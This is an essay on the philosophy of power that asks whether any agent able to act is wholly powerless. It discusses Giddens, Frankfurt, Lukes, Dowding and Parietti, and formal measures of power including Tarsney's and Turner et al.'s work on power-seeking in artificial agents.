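# Power and agency: is any agent that can act ever wholly powerless?

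## What does it mean to have power?

Social theorists and political philosophers usually understand power as the ability of a person, or of a group that can act together, to bring about outcomes. This old definition is broad enough to cover both a government that can raise taxes and a child who can open a window. It implies that almost everyone has some power, and that only someone who cannot act at all has none. Many people find this odd, because it means that prisoners, slaves and the destitute, whom most of us would call powerless, have some power.

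Whether that consequence is true, and whether it matters, depends a good deal on what we mean by "power" and "powerless". An ordinary example helps to distinguish the meanings. A tenant rents a flat by the month, and her landlord, who owns the whole building, has told her that the rent will go up by a fifth. Suppose that no law limits the increase, that other people are waiting for flats, and that the landlord does not bargain. The tenant says that she is powerless, and everyone knows what she means. Yet she can pay, give notice, or refuse to pay and see what happens, and she can still do other things, such as talk to the neighbours or repaint the kitchen.

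Thomas Hobbes, in chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), defined a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". The means have to be present, so money that a tenant may inherit in ten years is no power now. The good is "apparent" because it only has to seem good to the person seeking it, so if the tenant wants to stay in a damp, overpriced flat, the money in her account is power. Hobbes divided the means into natural powers, which are faculties of body or mind such as strength, prudence and eloquence, and instrumental powers, such as riches, reputation and friends, which people acquire through natural powers or luck and use to acquire more. Friends count because they are "strengths united", so a tenant backed by forty neighbours has more power than a tenant alone. For the same reason, Hobbes thought the greatest human power was that of a commonwealth, in which one person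 or body can use the powers of nearly everybody.

It is less clear that Hobbes thought everyone has some power. His general definition seems to imply it, since almost everyone has the means to some good. But he described natural power as the "eminence" of the faculties and gave *extraordinary* strength as an example, which suggests that a faculty has to stand out from other people's to count as power. He called the sciences "small Power" because they are not eminent and few people recognise them. So he thought that power comes in degrees and, at least some of the time, depends on being ahead of others.

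### Power-to and power-over

Hobbes's general definition involves only one person and a good that person wants, such as a meal or a dry kitchen. Theorists call this *power-to*, the ability of an agent to bring about outcomes, whether or not other people are involved. *Power-over* is the ability of one agent to affect what another agent does, wants or can choose. The landlord has power over the tenant in this sense because he can get her to either pay more or move out, when she otherwise would do neither.

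Many of the best-known definitions of power in social science treat it as power-over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) reviews them. The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance. For the American political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Hobbes and, more recently, Hanna Pitkin treat power as power-to. Pitkin pointed out that the word "power" comes from the Latin *potere*, to be able.

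Theorists disagree about how power-to and power-over are related. In the second edition of *Power: A Radical View* (2005), Steven Lukes treats power-over as a sub-species of power-to, since having others in your power is one of the many things you may be able to bring about. In the first edition (1974), he had argued against defining power as power-to because that definition hides the conflict between people that makes power worth studying. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that the two are different concepts and should not be merged. Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, argues that power-to also refers to social relations, and that the two terms pick out aspects of a single concept. *The Grammar of Social Power* defends the view that an agent's power always consists in a relation between the agent and an outcome, and that not all social power reduces to power-over.

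This dispute affects whether the tenant counts as having power. If social theorists should care only about power-over, her freedom to repaint the kitchen is irrelevant, and she may well have no power in the sense that matters. If power-over is a special case of power-to, she already has some power, and the open question is whether any of it is power over the landlord.

Keith Dowding, a political scientist who studies power using rational choice theory, calls the pair *outcome power* and *social power*. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) quotes his definitions. Outcome power is "the ability of an actor to bring about or help bring about outcomes". Social power is the ability "deliberately to change the incentive structure of another actor or actors" so as to bring about or help bring about outcomes. In an interview with New Philosopher, Dowding described social power as a subset of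 outcome power, since one way to get certain things is to get other people to do them.

Dowding's definition of outcome power covers contributors because it includes the words "help bring about". If the landlord would drop the rent increase after forty tenants signed a letter, no single tenant could bring that about, but each could help, so each has some outcome power over the rent. Without those words, hardly anyone would have power over anything that people do together. The word "deliberately" makes social power narrower than power-over. If a tenant puts off reporting a leak because the landlord has a short temper, which he regrets, he has affected what she does without meaning to. This is not social power on Dowding's definition. Lukes would be willing to count it as power, since he thinks that powerful people often induce deference they never intended. Dowding told New Philosopher that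 he puts forward his definitions for particular analyses and does not claim that they hold in all places and times.

### Ability, exercise and resources

Lukes and Dowding disagree about much else, but both think power can exist without being used. A landlord who could evict a tenant but never does still has the power to evict her.

Part of the reason is what people use the concept for. Lukes takes up a list of uses from Peter Morriss, whose *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* is the fullest defence of power as an ability. The first use is practical. Before the tenant complains about the boiler, she wants to know what the landlord could do in return, not just what he has done so far. The second is moral, since people escape blame by showing that they could not have prevented something. If a pipe bursts while the tenant is away, a neighbour with no key has an excuse, but one who had a key and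 stayed in bed does not. We can say this only if he had the power to stop the flood while he slept. The third use is to judge whole societies by how far citizens can meet their own needs and how far they are free from the power of others.

Morriss and Lukes both warn against two mistakes, which Lukes traces to the philosopher Anthony Kenny. The *exercise fallacy* is to equate a power with its use. Lukes finds it in Dahl and other political scientists of his school, who measured power by seeing who won disputed decisions. That method would find very little in the building, where the tenant has lived for six years without an open quarrel. But perhaps she has never complained because she expects that complaining would go badly for her. In that case the landlord gets his way without doing anything, and Lukes would say his power is all the greater for it.

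The *vehicle fallacy* is the mistake of equating power with the resources behind it. Lukes's example is the United States in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq, where military superiority turned out not to be the same as power. Hobbes saw something like this, even though his definition of power in terms of "means" seems to invite the mistake. He wrote that riches joined with liberality are power because they bring friends and servants, but that without liberality they only expose their owner "to Envy, as a Prey".

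How serious the second mistake is is still an open question. Dowding denies that it is always a fallacy and thinks the answer depends on how one measures the resources. He also counts things other than property as resources, including reputation, which Hobbes listed too. His example is a child at school who, however weak she is, never gives way to a bully, until the bully gives up. A tenant known for making a fuss has the same sort of resource, which a measure of her wealth would miss.

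A person can get what she wants without having the power to bring it about. Suppose the landlord forgets about the increase. The tenant keeps her old rent, but she did nothing to keep it and could have done nothing. Brian Barry, whose work Dowding built on, called this luck, which he defined as the probability of getting what you want without trying. He kept "power" for the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction one desires. Lukes and Haglund accept that some cases are plain luck. They object when Dowding extends the idea to people whose interests the social order serves year after year, because they suspect that unequal power keeps such an order going.

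### The claim that almost everyone has some power

An agent's *option set* is all the courses of action open to it at a given time. The tenant's option set includes paying, giving notice, refusing to pay and doing nothing. These are the options she has in her actual situation, with her current landlord and the money she has. Lukes calls this kind of ability context-bound, and contrasts it with ability that a person could use across a range of circumstances. Skill at negotiating is an ability of the second kind, and it adds little to her option set while her landlord will not negotiate.

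An *effective option* is an option whose choice changes what happens, or how likely something is to happen. The change has to be measured against something, and the natural comparison is with the agent's other options. In symbols: an option *a* is effective if the agent has some other option *b*, and there is some outcome *x*, such that

P(*x* | *a*) ≠ P(*x* | *b*),

where P(*x* | *a*) is the probability of *x* if the agent chooses *a*. It follows that effective options never come singly, because if *a* makes a difference compared with *b*, then *b* makes one compared with *a*. It follows too that doing nothing can be effective. If the tenant lets the deadline for giving notice go by, she is bound for another month.

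An agent is *incapacitated* if it has no effective option at all, for instance because it is dead, unconscious or completely unable to act. The ubiquity claim is then this: **every agent that is not incapacitated has some power.**

"Power" here has to mean power that an agent exercises by choice. John Locke defined power more broadly, as the ability to make or receive any change, and Lukes adds the ability to resist change. By these definitions, an unconscious patient has power because her body can receive treatment and recover. Lukes accepts such passive powers, giving the example of starving people's power to recuperate when someone feeds them. If passive powers count, even incapacitated people have power, so the claim that every agent that can act has some power still holds but no longer distinguishes those agents from people who cannot act.

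In these terms, the claim looks close to true by definition. An agent that is not incapacitated has an option that makes a difference, and making a difference sounds very much like bringing about an outcome. But one could still deny the claim. Suppose the landlord offers the tenant two sealed envelopes, one containing the old rent and one the new, and lets her pick. Her choice settles what she will pay, but she cannot tell the envelopes apart, so she cannot bring about the lower rent at will. Someone who follows Barry in tying power to the direction of one's desires could reasonably say that she has an effective option but no power over her rent. One can also accept the claim but doubt that it applies very widely, because there may be living, conscious people who have no effective option. The sociologist Anthony Giddens started from action instead, and argued that to act at all is already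 to have power.

### Three readings of "powerless"

When the tenant says that she is powerless, she could mean that she is *wholly powerless*, that is, that she has no power over anything. The ubiquity claim rules out only this reading. She more likely means that she has no power over a particular outcome, the rent, or a particular person, the landlord.

The case as first described makes the tenant powerless over the rent, which goes up by a fifth whatever she does. She may still have some power over the landlord. She may be able to make him spend his Saturday on a leaking pipe, and if she stops paying, he will have to do something about it. Making her powerless over him as well requires further assumptions. Suppose that he lives abroad and never opens his post, and that an agency runs the building on standing instructions. If a tenant leaves or does not pay, the agency replaces them on the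 same day, at the new rent and at no cost to him. Now nothing she does affects what he does, wants or can choose. She is powerless over both the rent and the landlord, but she is not wholly powerless, because she still decides whether she lives in the flat next month, what she goes without to pay for it, and what colour the kitchen is.

Her lack of power over the rent also does not show that somebody is holding her down. Dowding calls this inference the "blame fallacy", and Lukes warns against a similar "paranoid fallacy". Rents can rise across a city because thousands of buyers, lenders, builders and planners pursue their own business, without anyone intending the result. Lukes adds, however, that people are very often powerless because of what others do, or because others who could help them do not.

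The tenant has some power if she has even one effective option, however small the difference it makes. Lukes mentions his own capacity to move air when he speaks. How much power she and the landlord each have is a harder question. The answer is clear when one agent can bring about everything the other can and more, but that is rare. Here, the landlord sets the rent but does not choose what the tenant cooks. In such cases, Lukes argues, we have to judge which outcomes matter more by how they affect people's interests. A judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who can only choose from a wider range of lesser penalties. By that standard the landlord has far more power than the tenant. Few people would hesitate to agree, but the conclusion rests on a value judgment about rent and cooking that we could not reach by counting options. Other theorists have tried to do better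 with numerical measures, which at least allow us to ask whether an agent's score is ever exactly zero.

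## Does being able to act already amount to having power?

Whether anyone's power could be exactly zero depends partly on whether a person can act and still have no power. Giddens argues in *The Constitution of Society* (1984) that no one can, because "action logically involves power in the sense of transformative capacity", meaning the capacity to change how things go. If he is right, we can tell that the tenant has some power from the fact that she acts, without looking into her circumstances.

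Giddens does not number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. An agent could have acted otherwise.
2. Acting otherwise would have made a difference to what happened.
3. To be able to make a difference is to have some sort of power.
4. So every agent has some power.

If the first three statements are true, the fourth must be too. Giddens also accepts the argument in reverse, which means that people who lose the capability to "make a difference" stop being agents. So he is not claiming that every living human being has power. An unconscious patient is not a counterexample, because on his account she is not an agent while unconscious.

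Giddens does not require that people intend what they bring about. In an example he borrows from philosophers of action, a submarine officer who means to change course pulls the wrong lever and sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer still exercised agency in sinking the ship. Weber had tied power to carrying out one's own will, but Giddens thinks the capacity to change things comes before questions about will and intention.

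He writes that to be an agent is to be able to use a range of causal powers, including the power to influence what other people do with theirs. The four steps of the argument don't support the part about influencing others. A castaway alone on an island can light a fire or let it go out, and so can act otherwise and make a difference, with nobody there to influence. At most, the argument establishes that agents have power-to. Whether they have any power over others depends on who else is around and how those people respond.

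### Having no choice

Giddens answers the obvious objection that many people "have no choice" by arguing that they are still acting. He contrasts them with someone who blinks because something has moved quickly near his eyes, which happens whatever the person wants. The tenant might say she has no choice when she pays the higher rent, but her payment depends on her reasons. She reads the letter, works out what she can cut from her budget, and changes the standing order at the bank. If she stopped caring where she lived, or inherited a house, she would not pay.

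Giddens was arguing against sociologists who treated social constraints as if they were forces of nature that move people regardless of what they understand. Blunden (2026), in *Anthony Giddens' Critique of Structuralism*, quotes his claim that social science has no separate kind of "structural explanation", because every explanation refers at least implicitly to people's reasoning as well as their circumstances. On Blunden's reading, what people do under constraint looks inevitable because we take for granted that they will act rationally on the few options they have. A shortage of flats can explain why nearly every tenant in a city pays a rent increase, but only if we add that tenants want to stay housed and know how few flats there are.

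This is a good argument that constraint does not turn action into mere movement. But it does not quite establish Giddens's first step, because someone might act for their own reasons and still have had no alternative.

### Frankfurt's case

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such a person in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not interfere, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will make sure that Jones decides and acts as Black wants. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wanted, and Black does nothing. Later writers usually give Black a device, hidden in Jones's brain, that watches Jones and would intervene if necessary.

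Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet it seems fair to hold him responsible, since Black played no part in what he did. The case also bears on power. Suppose the action is signing a lease. Jones reads the lease, likes the terms and signs. He has plainly acted, but he could not have failed to sign, whatever he had been inclined to do. Giddens says that people are the agents of events in which they could, at any stage, have acted differently. He would therefore have to say that Jones was not an agent when he signed, which is hard to believe.

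Giddens could reply that Jones did have a small alternative. Jones could have begun to lean the other way, which would have set off the device. Philosophers call this a "flicker of freedom". If the flicker is something Jones can choose, he has an effective option, because it is up to him whether the device fires. But the flicker may be involuntary. If the device responds to a blush, or to a brain pattern that comes before any decision, Jones has little if any control over whether it fires.

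Critics of Frankfurt such as Robert Kane and David Widerker raise a different objection. The device has to predict Jones's decision from some earlier sign. If the sign is completely reliable, something settled Jones's decision before he made it, and people who think free decisions cannot be settled in advance will deny that he decided freely. If the sign is not completely reliable, Jones could have decided otherwise before the device had time to act. Philosophers still disagree about whether any version of the case can avoid both problems.

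Even if Frankfurt is right, his case weakens Giddens's argument for the ubiquity claim more than the claim itself. The device covers only one decision, so Jones can still choose which pen to sign with and what to have for lunch. To leave him with no alternatives, it would have to cover every choice in his life without ever needing to intervene. Nobody lives like that, but if we can describe such a life without contradiction, acting does not logically require being able to act otherwise. Although this Jones would hold a job and raise children, he would count as incapacitated because he would have no effective option.

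It is harder to say whether he would have any power. He brings things about, so he seems to have outcome power in Dowding's sense, but he has none in Barry's sense because he cannot make any outcome different. The two kinds of power usually go together, but a person can have one without the other even when no brain device is involved. If the tenant reports a leak just before her neighbour would have, she brings the plumber to the building, though the plumber would have come anyway.

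### Determinism and "could have"

Determinism would seem to remove alternatives on a larger scale. It is the thesis that the state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. If it is true, the tenant's decision to pay followed from facts that held long before she was born, so she was never going to do anything else. Her option set would seem to have only one member, and so would everyone else's, including the landlord's.

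One answer to this worry draws on G. E. Moore's suggestion in *Ethics* (1912) that when we say someone could have done otherwise, we often mean only that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. This can be true even if determinism is true. In the same way, a glass that stayed on its shelf would have broken if someone had thrown it at the wall, even though nobody was going to throw it.

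This conditional reading suits the study of power. When the tenant wonders whether to complain about the boiler, she wants to know what would happen if she did. Her question is the same whether or not the state of her brain has already settled what she will do. The formal definition of an effective option needs the same conditional reading. It compares P(*x* | *a*) with P(*x* | *b*), the probabilities of an outcome given two different choices. In ordinary probability theory, P(*x* | *b*) is the probability of *x* and *b* together, divided by the probability of *b*. If determinism is true and the tenant is going to choose *a*, then the probability of *b*, given the whole past, is zero, and we cannot divide by zero. So we have to read P(*x* | *b*) as how likely *x* would be if she were to choose *b*. The two probabilities can then differ even if she was always going to choose *a*.

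As it stands, though, the conditional reading credits people with abilities they lack. A patient under general anaesthetic may have healthy arms, and if she chose to raise one, it would go up, but she cannot choose anything. The reading implies that she can raise her arm, even though she is clearly incapacitated. We could add that the person must also be *able* to choose, but then we would be using the idea of ability to explain ability. Many philosophers who think determinism is compatible with free will instead say, roughly, that a person is able to choose when she can take in reasons and respond to them, so that she would have chosen differently given a good enough reason. The patient fails this test, while the tenant passes it, since she would refuse to pay if the rent went up tenfold.

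Peter van Inwagen, among others, disagrees, arguing that if determinism is true we have no real alternatives, whatever we would have done if we had chosen differently. On that view, the first step of Giddens's argument is true only if determinism is false. But even van Inwagen would need some way to describe the difference between a dictator and his prisoners in a deterministic world. What the dictator wants tends to happen, and if he wanted something else, that would tend to happen instead. Political theorists are mostly concerned with this difference when they talk about power, and it exists even if determinism is true.

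### Disconnected buttons and moving fingers

Acting differently does not always make a difference. Suppose someone tells a woman that the ten buttons on a panel control the heating, but there are no wires behind the panel. She presses the fourth button. The room would have been just as cold if she had pressed the seventh, or none. The tenant is in a similar position if the letting agency's website asks her to file her complaint under one of ten headings and then deletes it whichever she picks.

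Giddens has an answer to this, because by "acting otherwise" he means being able to intervene in the world, or to hold back from intervening, with the effect of influencing some process or state of affairs. In that sense, the woman cannot act otherwise with respect to the heating. Acting otherwise then does imply making a difference, but only because Giddens has defined it that way. Most people would say that she could have acted otherwise by pressing the seventh button, and that it would have done her no good.

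Pressing the seventh button would have made some difference, since her finger would have been a few centimetres further to the right. Small differences like this are why it is so hard to think of a choice that makes no difference to anything, but it is unclear whether being able to make them amounts to power.

If every change counts as an outcome, including the position of the agent's own finger, then anyone who can move has some power. The woman at the panel has power over her finger but not over the heating. If only changes outside her body count, she has power only if her actions can cause such changes. Moving a finger can have distant effects when it rings a doorbell, pulls a trigger, or gives a signal that someone across the room is waiting for.

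There is no obvious reason to count only effects outside the body as power. Someone who can bend a finger again after a stroke has regained an ability, perhaps after months of work. People who hesitate to call this power are mostly thinking of how little it amounts to, which is a good reason to call it a *small* power. Nobody studies politics to find out who can bend a finger, but that is only a reason to study more important outcomes.

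Giddens's own discussion of unintended consequences gives a better reason to hesitate over step 3. Someone flicks a switch to light a room. The light alerts a prowler, who runs down the road into a policeman and spends a year in gaol. None of this would have happened if the person had left the light off. Yet Giddens says that she did not cause the prowler to go to gaol, because that depended on too many other things. He writes that such consequences are not within "the scope of the agent's power". But flicking the switch is an effective option with respect to the prison sentence, since it makes the sentence more likely. So we can make a difference to an outcome without having power over it.

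This is consistent with what Giddens says about agency, as long as he means only that whoever can make a difference has power over *something*. The person at the switch has power over the light, which is all the ubiquity claim needs. But we cannot use his argument to find out what a particular person has power over. If the tenant moves out and the landlord happens to marry the woman who takes the flat, the tenant has changed the landlord's life but never had any power over whom he married.

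### Thompson's objection

The tenant could refuse to pay, and her refusal would make a difference. But she might say this is not much of an alternative, since she would probably lose the flat. The sociologist John B. Thompson thought Giddens had no satisfactory way to deal with people in her position. His 1984 essay on Giddens appeared in Spanish as *La teoría de la estructuración* (1988).

Thompson begins from Giddens's own view that people who own no property and have no other way to support themselves have to sell their labour. They may have a choice of jobs, but they have to take one. Giddens says they have only one *feasible* option, meaning the only one that someone who wants to survive would think reasonable.

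Yet Giddens also insists that an agent with no options is no longer an agent. Thompson points out that a person with one option has no options, because there is nothing else she could have done. So it seems that society can end someone's agency, which Giddens had wanted to deny. Giddens avoids this by distinguishing options from feasible options. Someone with only one feasible option is still an agent, because she has other options, which are unreasonable only in light of what she wants.

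Thompson thinks this saves agency only by making it irrelevant. If we ignore everything a person wants, she could have done otherwise in any situation we can imagine. Giddens even counts a bound and gagged prisoner as an agent. But everyone has wants, and Thompson doubts that an idea of agency that fits everyone in every situation can help us understand any particular person's situation. Giddens answered his critics at length in *A reply to my critics* (1989), but the distinction central to this dispute was already part of his theory in 1984.

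Giddens is right that wants do not take options away. Suppose the landlord cares only about money and would never consider leaving the rent as it is. He too has only one feasible option, as does a doctor who would never dream of taking a bribe to poison a patient. If having only one feasible option meant having no power, people would lose power whenever they became sure of what they wanted, and the greedy landlord would be as powerless as his tenant. The landlord and tenant differ in what they would lose by choosing otherwise, since he would lose some income if he left the rent alone and she could lose her home if she refused to pay.

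Thompson is right about what sociologists should study. In his example, a school-leaver has to choose between a youth scheme and unemployment benefit. We would learn a good deal about her prospects by asking why she has only these two options, and nothing from hearing that she is an agent. Thompson's answer is that her options depend on the survival and decline of productive industry. He wants sociologists to examine how people's options vary with class, age and sex, and how their wants vary too. Some people then turn out to have much more freedom than others. Giddens could accept all of this and still claim that the school-leaver has some power, so he and Thompson disagree mainly about whether that claim is worth making.

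Thompson overstates his case when he says that, on Giddens's definition, nobody in any situation could fail to be an agent. Giddens allows that people stop being agents when they can no longer make a difference. This excludes at least the dead and the unconscious, and may exclude some people who are awake.

### Must agents know what they can do?

The political theorist Guido Parietti gives a reason to doubt that making a difference is enough for power. In *On the Concept of Power* (2015), he begins by objecting that the usual definitions are circular. They define power as being *able* to get what you want from others, but being able to do something is having the power to do it. The definition then amounts to this: you have power if you have the power to get what you want from others. He argues that replacing "power" with "capacity" or "ability" does not remove the circularity.

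He suggests that we stop thinking of power as a thing that people possess and researchers could observe. Power belongs instead to the category of possibility, the opposite of necessity. He also distinguishes possibility from potential. When we say that a boy "has potential", we usually have in mind something particular that he should become and probably will. Powerful people, by contrast, can set their own ends and pursue them. If everything they did were necessary, they would have no power, however many others they dominated.

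This may not get us out of the circle, since "it is possible for her to leave" means much the same as "she can leave". But Parietti also makes a claim that does not depend on it. He argues that power has an objective side, which includes a person's resources and her place in society, and a subjective side, which is her own perception of what she can do. She needs both. People who think they are powerful when their situation leaves them hardly any room to act are deluded, and people who have plenty of room but cannot perceive it do not have power "in any meaningful sense" either.

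Parietti concludes that someone can dominate others while having very little power. His examples include the earl in Mervyn Peake's Gormenghast, who heads an enormous castle whose ritual is so strict that he is as powerless as everyone else. Giddens could reply that the earl is free to stop performing the ritual, but Parietti would ask whether the earl has ever thought of stopping.

Parietti seems to be right that agents must recognise their possibilities in order to have power, if we mean the power to bring about an outcome at will. To have that power, an agent must know which of its options leads to the outcome, or be able to find out. Suppose that the front door of the tenant's building has a keypad with a four-digit code, and that the agency has changed the code to 4719 without telling her. She is physically able to press 4719, and the door would open if she chose to do so, but if she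 chose to *open the door*, she would almost certainly fail, since her first guess has one chance in 10,000 of being right. She would say that she cannot get in, and we would agree with her. The tenant with the two sealed envelopes lacked power over her rent for the same reason.

Power that people fail to recognise may still be power. The short-tempered landlord may not know that his temper is why his tenants don't report leaks. On Parietti's account, he then has no power over whether they report them, but the tenants still have to live with the leaks. His knowledge matters if we want to know what he can do deliberately, but it matters much less if we want to know how far other people's lives depend on him.

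Nearly every human agent can meet Parietti's condition. In the introduction to *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens writes that people have the capacity to understand what they are doing while they do it. Someone with that capacity will almost always see that she could do something else, even if only stop. Parietti thinks that people who follow a deeply rooted social norm may be unable to see that they could break it. But they can still see that they have other choices, such as what to cook and when to go to bed, so they are not wholly powerless. A person who could make a difference but was wholly powerless in Parietti's sense would have to see no alternative to anything she did, and it is doubtful that she would then be acting for reasons at all. Jones would have the opposite problem if a device guarded his every choice. He would always think he had alternatives when he had none, and Parietti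 would presumably call him deluded.

### What the definitions already contain

Most of Giddens's conclusion follows from how he uses the words "agency" and "power". *Agency and change* quotes a passage from 1976 in which he already describes the transformative capacity of human agency as the capability to intervene in events and alter their course. In *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique*, a later chapter of the 1984 book, he calls power "the means of getting things done" and concludes that action directly implies it. If agents are people who can change the course of events, and power is the ability to do so, then every agent has some power by definition.

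People who define "agent" or "power" differently can reject the conclusion without making a mistake. If an agent is someone who acts for her own reasons, we cannot assume that every agent could have acted otherwise, and Frankfurt gives us some reason to doubt it. If having power means being able to get what you want, an agent might constantly affect what happens and still have no power, because she never knows which of her options will get her what she wants. The ubiquity claim could still be true of almost everyone on these definitions, but we would have to look at how people live to find out.

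Giddens does have a real argument for one claim, that people under heavy social constraint are usually still agents. The tenant who pays up and the worker who takes the only job available act for reasons, and something would change if they acted differently. The claim is not true by definition, since it would be false if social constraints pushed people around like a strong wind, or if nothing that poor and dependent people did ever had any effect. To refute it, a critic would have to find people who are awake and able to think but cannot make a difference to anything.

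## How can power be measured, and can the measure be zero?

A measure of power would let us define a counterexample to the ubiquity claim more exactly, as someone who is awake and gets the lowest possible score. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several measures that might work. Most of these researchers had other aims, such as comparing how much freedom people have or predicting how artificial agents will behave, but we can still ask what the lowest score on each measure is and who would get it.

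To compare the measures, suppose the woman at the control panel now has four buttons and must press exactly one, once, after which the heating never changes. On the *one-outcome panel*, all four buttons leave the room cold. On the *two-outcome panel*, one button makes the room warm and the other three leave it cold. On the *four-outcome panel*, each button produces a different temperature: cold, cool, warm or hot. For now, only the temperature counts as an outcome, not the position of her finger.

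### Counting options

The simplest measure is the number of options a person has. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms commit us to it. They were writing about freedom of choice, not power, but having more options is a natural first guess at what having more power consists in. Their axioms concern sets of options from which a person can pick one:

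1. Any two sets with only one option offer equal freedom.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom, or whether they are equal.

Suppose the tenant is choosing a colour for her kitchen. Axiom 1 implies that being allowed only blue is as good as being allowed only green. If we add white to both, axiom 3 implies that white and blue together are as good as white and green. Likewise, white alone is as good as yellow alone, so adding green to both makes white and green as good as yellow and green. White and blue are therefore as good as yellow and green, although the two pairs have no colour in common. Similar steps show that all pairs are equally good, as are all sets of three, all sets of four, and so on. Axiom 2 implies that white and green are better than white alone. Adding blue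 to both shows that three colours are better than two. Repeating this step shows that a larger set is always better, so only the number of options matters.

Pattanaik and Xu called this principle "naive", and one could take their result as a reason to reject one of the axioms. Axiom 3 looks the weakest. It implies that if white alone and blue alone offer equal freedom, adding off-white to each leaves them equal, even though white and off-white hardly offer a choice compared with blue and off-white. In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) proposed comparing the range that the options cover, and looked for ways to settle conflicts between range and number.

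All sets with one option tie at the bottom of the ranking by number because of axiom 1, however good or bad the option is. A tenant who has to stay in her flat for ever and a tenant who has to leave tonight are equally unfree by this measure, since neither has a choice. Nothing ranks lower, because economists usually rank only non-empty sets. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, a set of lecture slides, adds the empty set as an optional extra and ranks it below all the others. But it is hard to think of anyone the empty set would describe. Even a patient under anaesthetic has one option if lying still counts as a course of action, though she has none if an option has to be something she could choose.

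Either way, the axioms rank sets of options but don't fix a zero point. We could score a one-option set as 1, because it has one member, or as 0, because it offers no alternative, and the ranking would stay the same.

A worse problem for our purposes is that the woman scores 4 on all three panels, because each has four buttons. That is well above the minimum, even on the panel where no button affects the temperature. We could fix this by counting temperatures instead of buttons, which gives 1, 2 and 4. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem allows this, because it applies to whatever we call an option. But counting outcomes works only when each button produces its outcome for certain. Suppose one button warms the room with a probability of 60 per cent and another with a probability of 61 per cent. Both can lead to the same two outcomes, but her choice of button still changes the probability that the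 room warms.

### Sets of achievable probabilities

The philosopher Christian Tarsney avoids this problem by comparing probabilities. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are. He uses it to examine the worry that artificial agents would seek power whatever their final goals, but his definitions apply to any agent. A *lottery*, in his sense, is a list of the possible final outcomes with a probability for each. Every plan that an agent could follow, including a plan to toss a coin, produces some lottery, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of them. Tarsney offers several ways to make "wider" precise, including these:

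- **Inclusion.** Situation A gives at least as much power as situation B if every lottery available in B is also available in A. It gives more power if A offers other lotteries as well.
- **Interiority.** A gives more power than B if A extends the range in every direction. Starting from any lottery available in B, the agent in A could move a little probability from any outcome to any other.
- **Permuted inclusion.** This is the same as inclusion, except that we may first swap the outcomes around. A choice between cool and hot then gives as much power as a choice between cold and warm.

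To apply these to the panels, we can treat the four temperatures as the corners of a tetrahedron. Each point in the solid is a lottery, and the closer it lies to a corner, the more likely that temperature is. On the one-outcome panel, the woman can reach only the "cold" corner. On the two-outcome panel, she can reach the whole edge between "cold" and "warm", because she can toss a coin or roll a die to decide which button to press. On the four-outcome panel, she can reach every point in the solid. Tarsney calls this *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty.

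Inclusion ranks her power as greater in each panel than in the one before. Permuted inclusion gives the same order, and would still do so if the two-outcome panel offered cool and hot instead of cold and warm. Interiority is stricter and ranks no panel above another, because the corner and the edge lie on the surface of the tetrahedron, not inside it.

The lowest position is to have only one lottery. Tarsney's example is an agent after its destruction, whose only remaining strategy is to do nothing, with probability 1. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, then survival gives at least as much power as destruction, and usually more. He admits that this idealises a little. For example, a living person cannot make their life insurance pay out by doing nothing. But the destroyed agent still has only one lottery, even if a surviving agent could not match it.

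An agent is in this lowest position exactly when it is incapacitated, since it has effective options if and only if some of its options lead to different lotteries.

There is only one top position but many bottom ones. If one woman can get only a cold room and another can get only a warm room, each has a set of options containing a single lottery, and neither set includes the other. Swapping the outcomes makes these two women equal, but it doesn't make them equal to a third woman who can get only an even chance of cold or warm, even though all three are as low as anyone can be. This is a small example of Tarsney's finding that his relations leave many situations unranked.

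Tarsney also considers measuring power with a single number. For each set of outcomes, we find the highest probability the agent can give it, then average these probabilities. The four temperatures form 16 sets, including the empty set and the set of all four. On the one-outcome panel, the eight sets that contain "cold" get probability 1 and the other eight get 0, so the average is 1/2. On the two-outcome panel, the woman can guarantee any of the twelve sets that contain "cold" or "warm", so her average is 3/4. On the four-outcome panel, she can guarantee every set except the empty one, so her average is 15/16.

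An agent with no effective option, such as an unconscious patient, always scores 1/2 by this method, however many outcomes there are, so a score of 1/2 doesn't indicate a fair amount of power. In any one lottery, the probabilities that the room will and won't be warm add up to 1, as do those for every other set of outcomes and its opposite. If the agent has only that lottery, its scores therefore average 1/2. If it has more than one, some pairs add up to more than 1, which raises the average.

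### The best an agent could do, on average

The same thing happens with a better-known measure, from research on reinforcement learning, in which artificial agents learn to maximise a reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their agent moves between *states*, and its actions determine, perhaps only with some probability, which state comes next. A goal is a function *R* that assigns a reward to every state, and at each step the agent collects the reward of the state it is in. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Let *V*(*s*) be the highest total that an agent starting in state *s* could expect to collect. We do not know which goal the agent has, so we draw *R* at random from some range of goals and take the average, which we write as E. Then

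POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't choose where it starts. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

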